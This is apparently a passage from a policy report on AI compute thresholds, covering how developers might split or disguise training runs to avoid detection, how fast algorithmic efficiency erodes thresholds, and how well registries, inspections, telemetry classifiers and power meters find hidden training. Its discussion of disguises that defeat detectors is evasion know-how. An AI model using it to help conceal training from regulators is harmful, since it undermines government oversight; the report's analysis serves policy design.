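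The simulation also assumes that a developer would be willing to train for up to two years. A long run makes sense only if nobody can overtake it by starting later with better chips, better methods or more money. The longest worthwhile run is therefore roughly

*T* = 1 / (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃)

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of chip performance per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. At today's rates *T* is about four and a half months. It reaches two years only if an international agreement has slowed all three, which is the world Rahman has in mind. Rahman says that runs of six months would still cross the relevant thresholds. The simulated developer also has an unlimited supply of good training data, though, which real developers do not.

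A developer who crossed a threshold in this way would get a less capable model than the same compute would produce in a single data centre. A small site can usually hold only a small model, and training a small model for a very long time brings diminishing returns. At the largest scales in the simulation, most of the compute is wasted, either for this reason or in merging the copies. A government worried about dangerous abilities should therefore be less alarmed by a scattered run of 10^26 FLOP than by a centralised run of the same size.

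### Ways of finding a hidden run

Rahman also rated six countermeasures:

| Countermeasure | Effect on private groups | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location verification | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Registration rules that count memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
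| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Caps on internet speeds | High | Low | Extreme |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and no tests support them. Rahman recommends the first four measures and rejects the last two.

The inefficiency of distributed training makes a chip registry more effective, because a developer who needs several times as many chips for the same result has to obtain more of them without appearing in the registry. This works only if the registry covers most chips, and one that began today would miss those already sold. Some of those chips also could not support location verification, and that gap would last until they wore out or became obsolete.

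Whistleblower programs work better against scattered runs than against a single data centre, because installing and maintaining machines at many sites takes more people. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden run has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of *n* people reports it is then 1 − 0.99^*n*, or about 10% for ten people and 87% for 200. The 87% figure is probably too high, because real colleagues influence one another and an employer may tell most of them very little. Rewards could raise each person's chance of reporting. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would create similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports, but not for reporting undeclared training runs.

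The United States and Russia set a precedent for short-notice inspections when they visited each other's nuclear sites after 2011. Inspecting one site could yield evidence about the rest of the network, but inspectors first need a reason to visit it. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous.

Financial investigators could supply that reason by tracing purchases of chips, property and electrical equipment. Banks and governments already look for people who split a large payment into small ones to avoid reporting rules, and investigators could look for similarly split hardware purchases. Rahman thinks investigators would easily notice a private company spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in a market economy. This method should therefore work best at 10^26 FLOP, where hiding a run is most expensive,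 and less well at the lower thresholds, where the purchases would stand out less.

Monitoring internet traffic is a much weaker method. Most traffic is encrypted, so the monitor would see how much data passed between which addresses but not what the data was. The monitor may have little to recognise, because low-communication training methods were designed to keep the amount of data small. A site may need less bandwidth than an average American household has.

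The search would also collect bulk records of who communicates with whom, including those of millions of people suspected of nothing. This would be much like the NSA's telephone program, but less likely to succeed. Some of the activity it recognised would be innocent. For example, CHTC's *Breaking the GPU Bottleneck* (2026) describes how researchers in Wisconsin broke AI training into small pieces and ran them at scattered sites to prove that training does not have to be centralised.

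Kryś and colleagues are a little more hopeful about a narrower version, in which cloud providers compare how much data their customers' clusters exchange and with which addresses. This might reveal a run that a customer had split among several providers. It would affect far fewer people, but the providers would have to share information about their customers, and Kryś and colleagues think a determined developer could probably disguise the pattern.

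### What ordinary investigation leaves for monitoring to do

Governments already use informants, inspections and financial inquiries in ordinary investigations. If these methods would find most hidden training runs, broader monitoring is necessary only for what it adds. Suppose there are ten hidden runs and ordinary investigation would find seven. A monitoring system that finds six would add between zero and three, depending on how many of those six runs the investigators would have missed. The Board found this kind of overlap in the telephone records program, which mostly repeated what the FBI had learned by other means.

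Traffic monitoring does badly on every part of the legal test. If Rahman is right about its effect, it barely meets the suitability requirement, and less intrusive methods would find more. Caps on internet speeds are suitable because they would hinder private groups, but no plausible benefit could justify the burden on the whole population, so they are disproportionate.

The case for a chip registry is stronger, because it would help with ordinary investigations. An investigator with a tip about a warehouse could check whether its chips were registered, and an unexplained gap in the records could prompt an inspection. Informants are also least useful against foreign governments, which can keep their staff out of reach, and Rahman expects a registry to do somewhat better there. A government would still have to show that the registry produced leads it could not get from sellers' records and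 customs data.

Ordinary investigation also depends on some legal duty to report, because an employee cannot expose an undeclared run as an offence if the law does not require anyone to declare it. Requiring developers to report their runs, the mildest form of compute monitoring, may therefore be necessary even if the reports never directly reveal a hidden run. This argument does not justify inspecting every customer's workload.

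Ordinary methods can be intrusive too. Financial surveillance can generate reports on many innocent people, and a reward program may encourage false accusations. A fair comparison with traffic monitoring would count these harms. But investigators using ordinary methods can usually start with a particular company or purchase, while traffic monitoring has to cover everyone from the start.

### Whether developers have a reason to scatter their training

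The simplest reply to these concerns is that spreading a run across many sites is expensive and inconvenient, so companies that can build a large data centre will do so. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, trained its later and larger INTELLECT-3 centrally, though it originally aimed to spread training across the internet. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they spread training over long distances. Even a distributed run may be conspicuous. The study's example divides a 10-gigawatt run among a dozen sites, each of which would use about 800 megawatts.

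Under present laws, developers also have little to gain by hiding their training. The penalty for violating SB 53 is at most $1 million, so it would make no sense for a company to spend billions of dollars to avoid the law's duties. The United States no longer requires reports on large clusters, so developers there have no such rule to evade by using smaller ones.

This reply depends on how strict the law is. A ban on large training runs would give some developers a much stronger motive to split training across sites, and so would export controls that kept them from building a large cluster openly. Rahman accepts that the extra cost is unattractive today but expects some developers to pay it if regulation blocks the cheaper route. Compute monitoring could therefore work much less well alongside a ban than alongside a modest reporting duty.

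The technique can also improve for reasons unrelated to evasion. Google wants to keep training when chips fail, use idle machines in distant places, and combine old and new chips in one run. Kryś and colleagues point to other lawful benefits, such as training on private data that never leaves its owner's machines and giving people an alternative to a few dominant companies. The resulting methods will be available to everyone, including the few who want to evade monitoring.

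Kryś and colleagues warned in July 2025 that these methods were eroding governments' ability to detect large runs, and that work on identity checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly to compensate. They were right about the direction of change, since the leading models trained this way had about 10 billion parameters when they wrote, and Covenant-72B passed 70 billion within a year. Ansari calls the assumption of large, identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile" and thinks it could fail within a decade. Kryś and colleagues still expect the largest companies to stay ahead, because those companies can adopt any improvement themselves. They also think export controls will remain useful, because distributed training still needs a large number of chips.

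The argument from cost is the stronger one for the leading companies and today's laws. It is weaker for the lower thresholds, which a scattered run could cross at a modest price, and weaker still for any future law that gave developers a serious reason to hide. Governments can track progress in scattered training without surveillance, because the public projects announce how large their runs are. If one of them reached 10^25 FLOP at close to the efficiency of an ordinary data centre, governments could no longer assume that a run of that size needs a large site.

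## Efficiency gains and the falling compute needed for a given ability

A compute threshold can stop covering dangerous models even when every developer obeys the law. Suppose a government sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP because only models trained with that much compute can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Some years later, a company with better methods trains a model with the same ability on 10^25 FLOP. The company does not have to report the model, so it has no need to hide the training or scatter it across small sites.

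How soon this happens depends on algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. If an old method needs *C* operations and a new one gets the same result with *C*/*f*, efficiency has improved by a factor of *f*. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an early use of this measure, found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet, the leading image-recognition system of 2012, with 44 times less compute, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year.

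### The historical estimate

The usual figure for language models is about threefold a year. It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who gathered test results for about 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters, *N*, and the amount of text it learns from, *D*:

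*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the model's error in predicting text, *E* is the part of the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues let each parameter and each piece of text count for more every year, as if better methods had made the model and its data larger, and calculated the yearly increases that fit the results. Because training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, the two rates combine into one. The compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months (95% interval five to 14 months), an improvement of 2.8 times a year (1.8 to 5.3).

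*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, compares the figure with two similar ones, a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of threefold a year in *The Price of Progress* (2025). The similarity is less reassuring because *The Price of Progress* started from the cost of running a finished model. It found that the price of reaching a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year, and arrived at threefold after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware.

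### Newer estimates, from 1.6 to 60 times a year

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. They then assumed that

ability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

where *k* measures how much extra compute helps and *b* measures the quality of the methods and data. To find *k*, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models in each family differ in size but share a recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. But the three families disagreed. The Llama 2 models implied fourfold a year and the Llama 3.1 models twentyfold, and the full range ran from no improvement to fiftyfold.

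The fastest estimate measures how much less compute developers need each year to match abilities that others have already reached. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has used to reach each level of ability. This is close to what a regulator needs to know, because a compute threshold loses coverage when developers who follow the leaders can match them with less compute. But each trend line is based on only a handful of models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written in February 2026 by Anson Ho, who co-wrote both earlier studies, notes that this kind of method sometimes gives absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year. Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from two to fifty.

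These studies all infer efficiency from models that other people trained for other purposes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran an experiment instead. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a representative training recipe and a public text dataset, then trained small models on combinations of the two. Efficiency improved by a factor of only 1.57 a year. Over the whole period, better data contributed a factor of 12 and better recipes a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, one ten-millionth of California's threshold, and they warn that many improvements may matter more at larger sizes.

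### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, provide the best evidence that efficiency gains depend on the size of the training run. They removed improvements from a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested had cut the compute needed by a factor of less than ten. They also compared Transformers with LSTMs, the design that Transformers replaced. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one, so its advantage grew with the size of the run.

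Gundlach and colleagues extend these trends to the scale of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, and estimate that efficiency improved 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of that gain, measured in logarithms, and the value of both changes depends on scale. At 10^16 FLOP, efficiency may have improved only about twentyfold in total, more slowly than computer hardware did. Developers with little compute thus benefited much less than the largest companies.

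Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates from them to about 100,000 times more compute. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is nearly 10,000 times higher still, and the trend could change at any point between the experiments and that threshold.

The paper's most useful finding for lawmakers is that the measured efficiency gain depends on the starting point. The efficiency of a recent type of Transformer grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs as developers use more compute, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers is fixed at twofold. Lawmakers who set a threshold in 2026 have Transformers in mind, so a historical rate that includes the switch from LSTMs may exaggerate how quickly the threshold will become outdated. However, Gundlach and colleagues did not test better data or the later stages of training, where much recent progress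 has taken place.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past gains favoured large runs but suggests another reason. Researchers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more compute each year. If so, government limits on compute would give them a reason to look for methods that work at small scale, and small models' slow progress so far would be a poor guide to their future progress.

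### How quickly a threshold decays

If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, an ability that takes *C*₀ operations today will take

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *g*^*t*

after *t* years. At threefold a year, what took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25, after two years. It takes 10^24 after a little over four, since ln(100) / ln(3) ≈ 4.2.

The cost falls faster than the compute needed, because chips improve too. If the price of each operation falls by a factor of 1.37 every year, the cost of reaching the same ability falls by a factor of 3 × 1.37 ≈ 4.1 every year. A training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $6 million in two years and $350,000 in four. The table repeats the calculation for slower and faster rates.

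| Yearly efficiency gain | Source of the rate | FLOP needed after two years | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Yearly fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times | Patel and Han | 4.1 × 10^25 | 10.2 | 2.2 times |
| 2.1 times | Gundlach and colleagues | 2.3 × 10^25 | 6.2 | 2.9 times |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 | 4.1 times |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues (2025) | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.6 | 8.2 times |
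| 10 times | Epoch AI | 10^24 | 2.0 | 13.7 times |

After five years, an unchanged threshold would be too high by a factor of about ten at the slowest of these rates, 243 at threefold a year, and 100,000 at the fastest. The evidence does not show which rate is most accurate, so a legislature cannot safely set a schedule of reductions in advance.

An ability that first appears well above the threshold stays visible for a while. If the first model with the ability used *C*₀ operations and the threshold is *T*, later models with the same ability stay above the threshold for ln(*C*₀/*T*) / ln(*g*) years. If the first model used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the threshold is 10^26, that is about a year and a half when the compute needed falls threefold a year, three and a half years at the slowest rate in the table, and eight months at the fastest.

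### Ability without a large training run

Distillation lets a developer train a small model on the output of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute. That figure leaves out the compute that went into the larger model, which is why distillation looks so efficient. Because it needs a stronger model to learn from, distillation spreads existing abilities much better than it creates new ones.

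Developers can also use more computation when a model is running. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this helps about as much as ten times more training compute. A threshold for training compute does not count this added computation. The owner still needs chips to run the model, though, so a chip registry might show the capacity even if no training report did.

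OpenAI's GPT-5 scored well above GPT-4.5 on Ho and colleagues' scale of ability, 2.65 against 2.09, but according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress* it took less compute to train, because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training a smaller model. Epoch AI thought this would probably not happen again with GPT-6, so the drop may have been a pause in the growth of training runs.

The cheapest route is to start from an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, can then adapt it to a new purpose. By the six-operations rule, fine-tuning a model of 30 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes

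6 × 30 billion × 100 million = 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP.

One chip rated at 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed could do it in about half a day. No workable threshold would catch a job of that size. Some users need no further training. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that in October 2026 the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

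### How far open-weight models lag behind

Anyone who relies on open-weight models gets abilities that trail those of the best closed models by a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, and it grew by a day each day because nobody released a better open-weight model.

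Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in hacking skills than in general ability, and hacking skills may matter more to a government. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, bases its estimate on a comparison of GLM 5.3 with earlier closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts two slightly older models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On general ability, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, so that gap is not steadily closing.

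All these figures compare public releases. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so a government that received reports on training runs might have more time to prepare than the published lags.

Ordinary efficiency gains cannot explain lags this short. If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by only about a quarter in 93 days. A developer that catches up in that time must have nearly as much compute as the leader, unusually good methods, or help from distillation. If it has the compute, a threshold in its own country could still cover it. A threshold is less likely to cover a developer that relied on better methods or distillation, and these explanations fit MIRI's high estimate for catching up.

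### Whether compute is a good enough proxy for risk

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that small new models often outperform much larger old ones, so a fixed threshold picks out the wrong models. She recommended thresholds that adjust over time, combined with other measures of risk.

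Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler replied to this kind of criticism in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy and should not by itself decide what a developer has to do, but they think regulators should use it as a first filter to select models for closer examination. Regulators can estimate compute before training begins, but they can't test a model's abilities until it exists. The Institute for Law & AI takes a similar position in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update thresholds and add other criteria, so the two sides are closer than they seem.

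The filter argument works well against the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because the closer examination can clear them. It works less well against the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because a model below the threshold never gets that examination, and efficiency gains let increasingly capable models fall below it.

Konstantin Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown offer a better answer to that problem in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Better efficiency has an "access effect", which lets more developers reach a given ability, and a "performance effect", which lets each developer do more with the compute it has. If efficiency triples in a year, a developer with a third of the leader's compute can match the leader's model from the year before, but the leader can build what would previously have taken three times its compute.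 New abilities therefore tend to appear first in the largest training runs, which regulators can identify with a compute threshold. By the time a smaller developer catches up, the government has had a chance to study the ability in the leader's model.

Gundlach and colleagues' results support this answer, since large developers seem to gain most from new methods. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that leading companies may also keep their improvements to themselves. That would strengthen the answer further, because it would slow everyone else down. But the paper argues that models with little compute will still catch up in the long run, as long as some improvements spread.

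Learning of an ability first helps only if the government can use the time. For hacking, it could have the leading models find and fix weaknesses before weaker models can exploit them. The danger then depends partly on the gap between attackers and defenders, so a threshold that follows the leading models remains useful. Hooker's criticism is strongest for a model that can help make a dangerous virus, because that model stays just as dangerous after better ones exist, unless the government has used the delay to build defences such as vaccines or controls on laboratory supplies.

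### Lower the threshold or let it lose its value

A government that wants to keep monitoring every developer with a given ability has to lower its compute threshold as efficiency improves, and the number of developers it monitors then rises quickly. By the CSIS count for May 2026, cutting the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would have raised the number of models covered from three to about 18. If each further tenfold cut also raised the number about sixfold, a threshold of 10^24 would cover about 110 models and one of 10^23 about 650.

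The kind of developer would also change. If a chip rated at 10^15 operations a second costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, which only a large company or a government is likely to spend. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs $1.4 million and one of 10^23 costs $140,000, which start-ups and university laboratories can afford. Even for them, a short report would be a modest burden. Workload classification would be much more intrusive at that level, because the classifier would have to examine all the ordinary scientific and commercial computing that costs as much.

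Keeping the threshold where it is protects those smaller developers, but monitoring can then miss a growing share of the models it was meant to find, because more models with the same ability fall below the threshold. The intrusion also grows, because more developers cross the threshold each year as budgets grow and chips get cheaper. In 2023, GPT-4 was one of the few models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but by May 2026 there were about 18 known ones.

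Whether either choice passes the necessity test depends on the aim. If the government wants early warning of new abilities, it can raise the threshold as the largest runs grow. It would still monitor only a few companies, and it would get early warning as long as new abilities kept appearing in the largest runs. However, the warning might give it only months of notice, and it could no longer track each ability as it spread.

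If the aim is to know about every model with a dangerous ability, the threshold has to keep falling, and the government needs to show that nothing less intrusive would do. For open-weight models, officials already have a less intrusive option. They can download the models and test them, as AISI does, without making anyone report a training run. This would miss a developer who trains a modest model in private. But someone who wants a dangerous ability that an open-weight model already has, or could acquire through fine-tuning, has little reason to train a model from scratch, so a lower threshold would find few such people. The argument for lowering it is strongest for abilities that no open-weight model yet has, though open-weight models currently seem to catch up in three to seven months.

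## What could count as proof before monitoring begins

The simplest case against compute monitoring is that it is useless because determined people can evade it. Ansari attributes the strongest version to Milton Mueller (not the Mueller who estimated the cost of the telephone program). He calls AI computing "just distributed computing" and argues that governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. If he is right, no trial could justify monitoring. But the argument holds only if evaders can afford the cost and usually succeed, and if the only purpose of monitoring is to catch them.

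### Testing the futility argument

Evidence is mixed on how hard monitoring is to evade. Rahman's simulated developer could cross the lower compute thresholds cheaply but needed billions of dollars to hide a run of 10^26 FLOP. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested ways of hiding training from a power meter. The only approach that often worked needed 93% to 267% more compute to produce an equally good model, so a 100-day run would take 193 to 367 days on the same chips. A government might accept that delay, but most companies would not. The tests used a model with only 30 million parameters, so the extra compute needed at full scale could be quite different.

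People who can evade a measure do not always succeed. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 130 sites of 16 chips each, running for up to two years. Suppose each site has a 2% chance of exposure in that time, independent of the others. The chance that no site is exposed is then only about 7% (0.98^130). A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 13 sites, and the chance rises to 77%. The 2% is hypothetical, but the comparison shows why the possibility of evasion is a much stronger argument about small runs than about large ones.

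The claim about purpose is the weakest, because a reporting duty can be useful without exposing anyone who is hiding. Ansari's standard for tamper-resistant hardware is realistic and suits monitoring in general. Under that standard, evasion should cost companies and private groups more than compliance, and a state that tampers with its chips should leave evidence that inspectors can find later.

The futility argument does hold against any promise that no hidden run exists. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that nobody can rule out hidden facilities with the capacity of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips if their owners actively conceal them. A government whose policy needs that certainty, such as one bound by a strict treaty, cannot get it from present methods. Other governments have to say what they expect monitoring to achieve short of certainty.

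### What each form of monitoring can claim

Monitoring might stop an evader, make evasion more expensive, delay it, or give investigators a lead. The table shows which of these each form of monitoring could plausibly do. The entries are judgements based on the evidence about each form, since no study has compared them all this way.

| Form of monitoring | Stops evasion | Raises its cost | Delays it | Produces leads |
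|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer reports | No | Slightly | No | Yes, if a report conflicts with other evidence |
| Identity checks | Only if the provider refuses the customer | Yes | Slightly | Yes |
| Chip registry | No | Yes, if unregistered chips are scarce | Yes | Yes |
| Location verification | No | Yes, for smugglers | Possibly | Yes |
| Workload classification | Only if someone can halt the job | Yes, through compute wasted on disguise | Yes | Yes |
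| Access to customers' data | Only if someone can halt the job | Yes, if evaders have to move elsewhere | Possibly | Yes, the most detailed |

Stopping or delaying an evader is useful only if someone acts on what the monitoring finds. Leads are the easiest benefit to test in advance, because a test team can plant something and see whether the system finds it.

Higher costs deter people only in proportion to what they hope to gain. Parshall uses a rule from the theory of arms inspections. If *P* is the chance of being caught, a rational actor evades only when

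*P* < gain / (gain + penalty)

If the chance of being caught is 20%, the penalty has to be at least four times the gain to deter anyone. Under SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, a developer who expected to gain $1 billion from a hidden run would be deterred only by a 99.9% chance of being caught. No monitoring system is likely to achieve that, so a government may deter more evasion by raising the penalty than by improving detection.

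### How much monitoring adds

A short formula can estimate what a monitoring system achieves that would not happen without it. The formula is an illustration and does not come from any of the studies.

contribution = coverage × detection rate × share not found by other means × share acted on in time

Suppose the system covers 80% of illicit training runs and detects 70% of those it covers. Ordinary investigators would have missed half of the detected runs, and officials act in time on 60% of those. The contribution is

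0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.168,

or about 17%. Out of 100 illicit runs, the system covers 80 and detects 56. Of those, 28 are runs that nobody else would have found, and officials act in time on about 17.

| Situation | Coverage | Detection | Not found otherwise | Acted on in time | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 17% |
| Perfect detector | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 24% |
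| Investigators would find nearly everything anyway | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.7% |
| Low coverage | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Evaders adapt | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 4% |

A perfect detector adds only seven percentage points. The third row resembles the telephone records program, which the Board found mostly repeated the FBI's work. A single low value in that row makes the system nearly worthless, however accurate it is.

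Coverage depends on what the government needs to know. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. But Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for the location of only 15%. A registry of owners could therefore start with good coverage, while inspectors who needed addresses would start with very little. The 15% comes from public sources and a search limited to large sites, so a government with legal powers should be able to locate more.

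Someone planning an illicit run will look for chips outside the system, so a system that covers 78% of chips will cover less than 78% of illicit runs. This is why coverage falls so far in the last row. The evader also learns to disguise the work, which lowers detection. But the formula leaves out the cost of these precautions. If they double the price of a run, some people will give up, and the true benefit will exceed 4%.

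Each value also has to be measured on the cases that remain after the previous step, because the runs that are easiest to detect may also be the ones that employees report. If investigators would have found only half of all illicit runs anyway, but 50 of the 56 detected ones, the contribution drops from 17% to under 4%. Evaluators who measured each value separately and multiplied the averages would still get 17%.

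### How false alarms multiply

Suppose a classifier examines 100,000 workloads, of which five are illicit. It detects 90% of illicit workloads and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

- Real cases flagged: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- Innocent workloads flagged: 99,995 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

About one flag in 220 is real, and the false ones bring roughly 1,000 innocent customers under suspicion. If an investigator needs two working days for each flag, nine people will spend a year checking them to find four or five illicit workloads.

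A second check can help a great deal. If it performs as well as the first and its errors are independent, about four real cases and ten innocent ones remain flagged. But the errors may not be independent, because a climate simulation that resembles AI training in its power use might also resemble it in its network traffic. Both checks would then flag it.

The example also assumes that the classifier can recognise an illicit workload. Existing classifiers recognise training, which is usually lawful. Officials would still have to compare each flag with what the customer had declared and work out whether the run was above the compute threshold. Power readings would be little help in estimating the run's size. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that, in the worst case, total power use could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the monitored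 chips could do in their declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster, less precise format. With more intrusive powers, including re-running the declared work under known conditions, an inspector could reduce the figure to 5.9% at best.

### What the telemetry study found

In 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote that monitoring through cloud providers still had unsolved problems, including how to make classifiers robust to evasion. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, have since carried out the kind of systematic test that Ansari found missing. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that a chip reports about itself (its telemetry), including power draw, temperature and memory use. None contains a customer's code, data or model.

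The researchers made 1,404 recordings on nine models of Nvidia GPU. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 that they tried to disguise. Another 352 were inference, the running of a finished model, and 185 were other work such as scientific computing and video processing. Overall, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. In the example of 100,000 workloads, that error rate would produce about 3,060 false alarms instead of 1,000.

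Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they devised new disguises and retrained the classifier to resist them. The original classifier missed some disguises almost completely. Once it had seen examples of a disguise, it caught every run that used that disguise. In the more realistic test, against disguises it had never seen, its accuracy averaged about 95%. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% when the evader had studied the classifier's inner workings. So a government would have to update the classifier and keep it secret, and the secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to check.

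Disguised training was easier to catch on several chips at once than on one, with detection of at least 99.6%. This is encouraging because serious training needs many chips. But no machine in the study had more than eight GPUs, and a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days needs about 29,000 H100s. The recordings averaged only five minutes of chip time. The study also did not test chips from other makers, evaders who write their own low-level software, or much of the mix of work in a real data centre.

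A larger gap is that the researchers assumed nobody could falsify the readings. A cloud customer usually can't, but the owner of the hardware might be able to. Kimpson and his colleagues note in their paper on power draw that the secure hardware and software needed to prevent this do not yet exist. The telemetry study therefore gives good evidence about customers who rent a few chips, and much less about a company or state hiding training in its own data centre.

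A meter on the building's power supply avoids that problem, because the operator does not control it. In Kimpson and colleagues' study of data-centre power, the detector identified training by its rhythm, as chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the detector still identified 87% of those runs within a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

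These results look better than the telemetry results but rest on weaker evidence, because all the power readings were simulated. The researchers set the false-alarm rate by choosing the detector's sensitivity, and that rate will hold in a real building only if ordinary work there resembles the work they modeled. They warn that lawful work with a regular rhythm, including some inference, can also trigger the detector. They plan to repeat the study with real equipment.

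### Evidence a government can gather beforehand

An adversarial test would fill one of the clearest gaps in the evidence. An independent team would hide training runs in a working data centre without telling the people running the detector when or where. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls for such tests because many verification technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested". At the usual 95% confidence level, a system that finds 20 hidden runs out of 20 could still have a true detection rate as low as 86%. It would have to find 59 out of 59 to show a rate of at least 95%. Passing would provide little evidence about disguises the team did not try, though failing would prove that a particular disguise works.

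Voluntary pilots are better for measuring false alarms. Cooperative data centres run thousands of innocent workloads, and a system that examines 3,000 of them without a false alarm probably has a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. A pilot also shows how much staff time the system uses and which customers it inconveniences. It could supply the power readings that Kimpson and his colleagues lacked, which companies treat as secret. But companies that volunteer have no reason to evade monitoring, so a pilot cannot show how well it would work on companies that do.

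Tests on past cases use people who really tried to hide. Parshall reports that illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s. BC Hydro, the electricity company, compared the power entering parts of its network with the power recorded on customers' meters, and cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as 16 AI chips with their cooling. The comparison is useful but limited, because the gap between supply and metered use came from theft, and a hidden AI site that paid its bill would leave no such gap.

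Analysts could run a similar test for chip tracking by taking a known smuggling case and working out when location checks would first have raised an alert. They should not know which companies were guilty, because warning signs are easy to find in a case that has already led to charges. Even then, the test would cover only smugglers who were caught, and those who escaped may have behaved differently.

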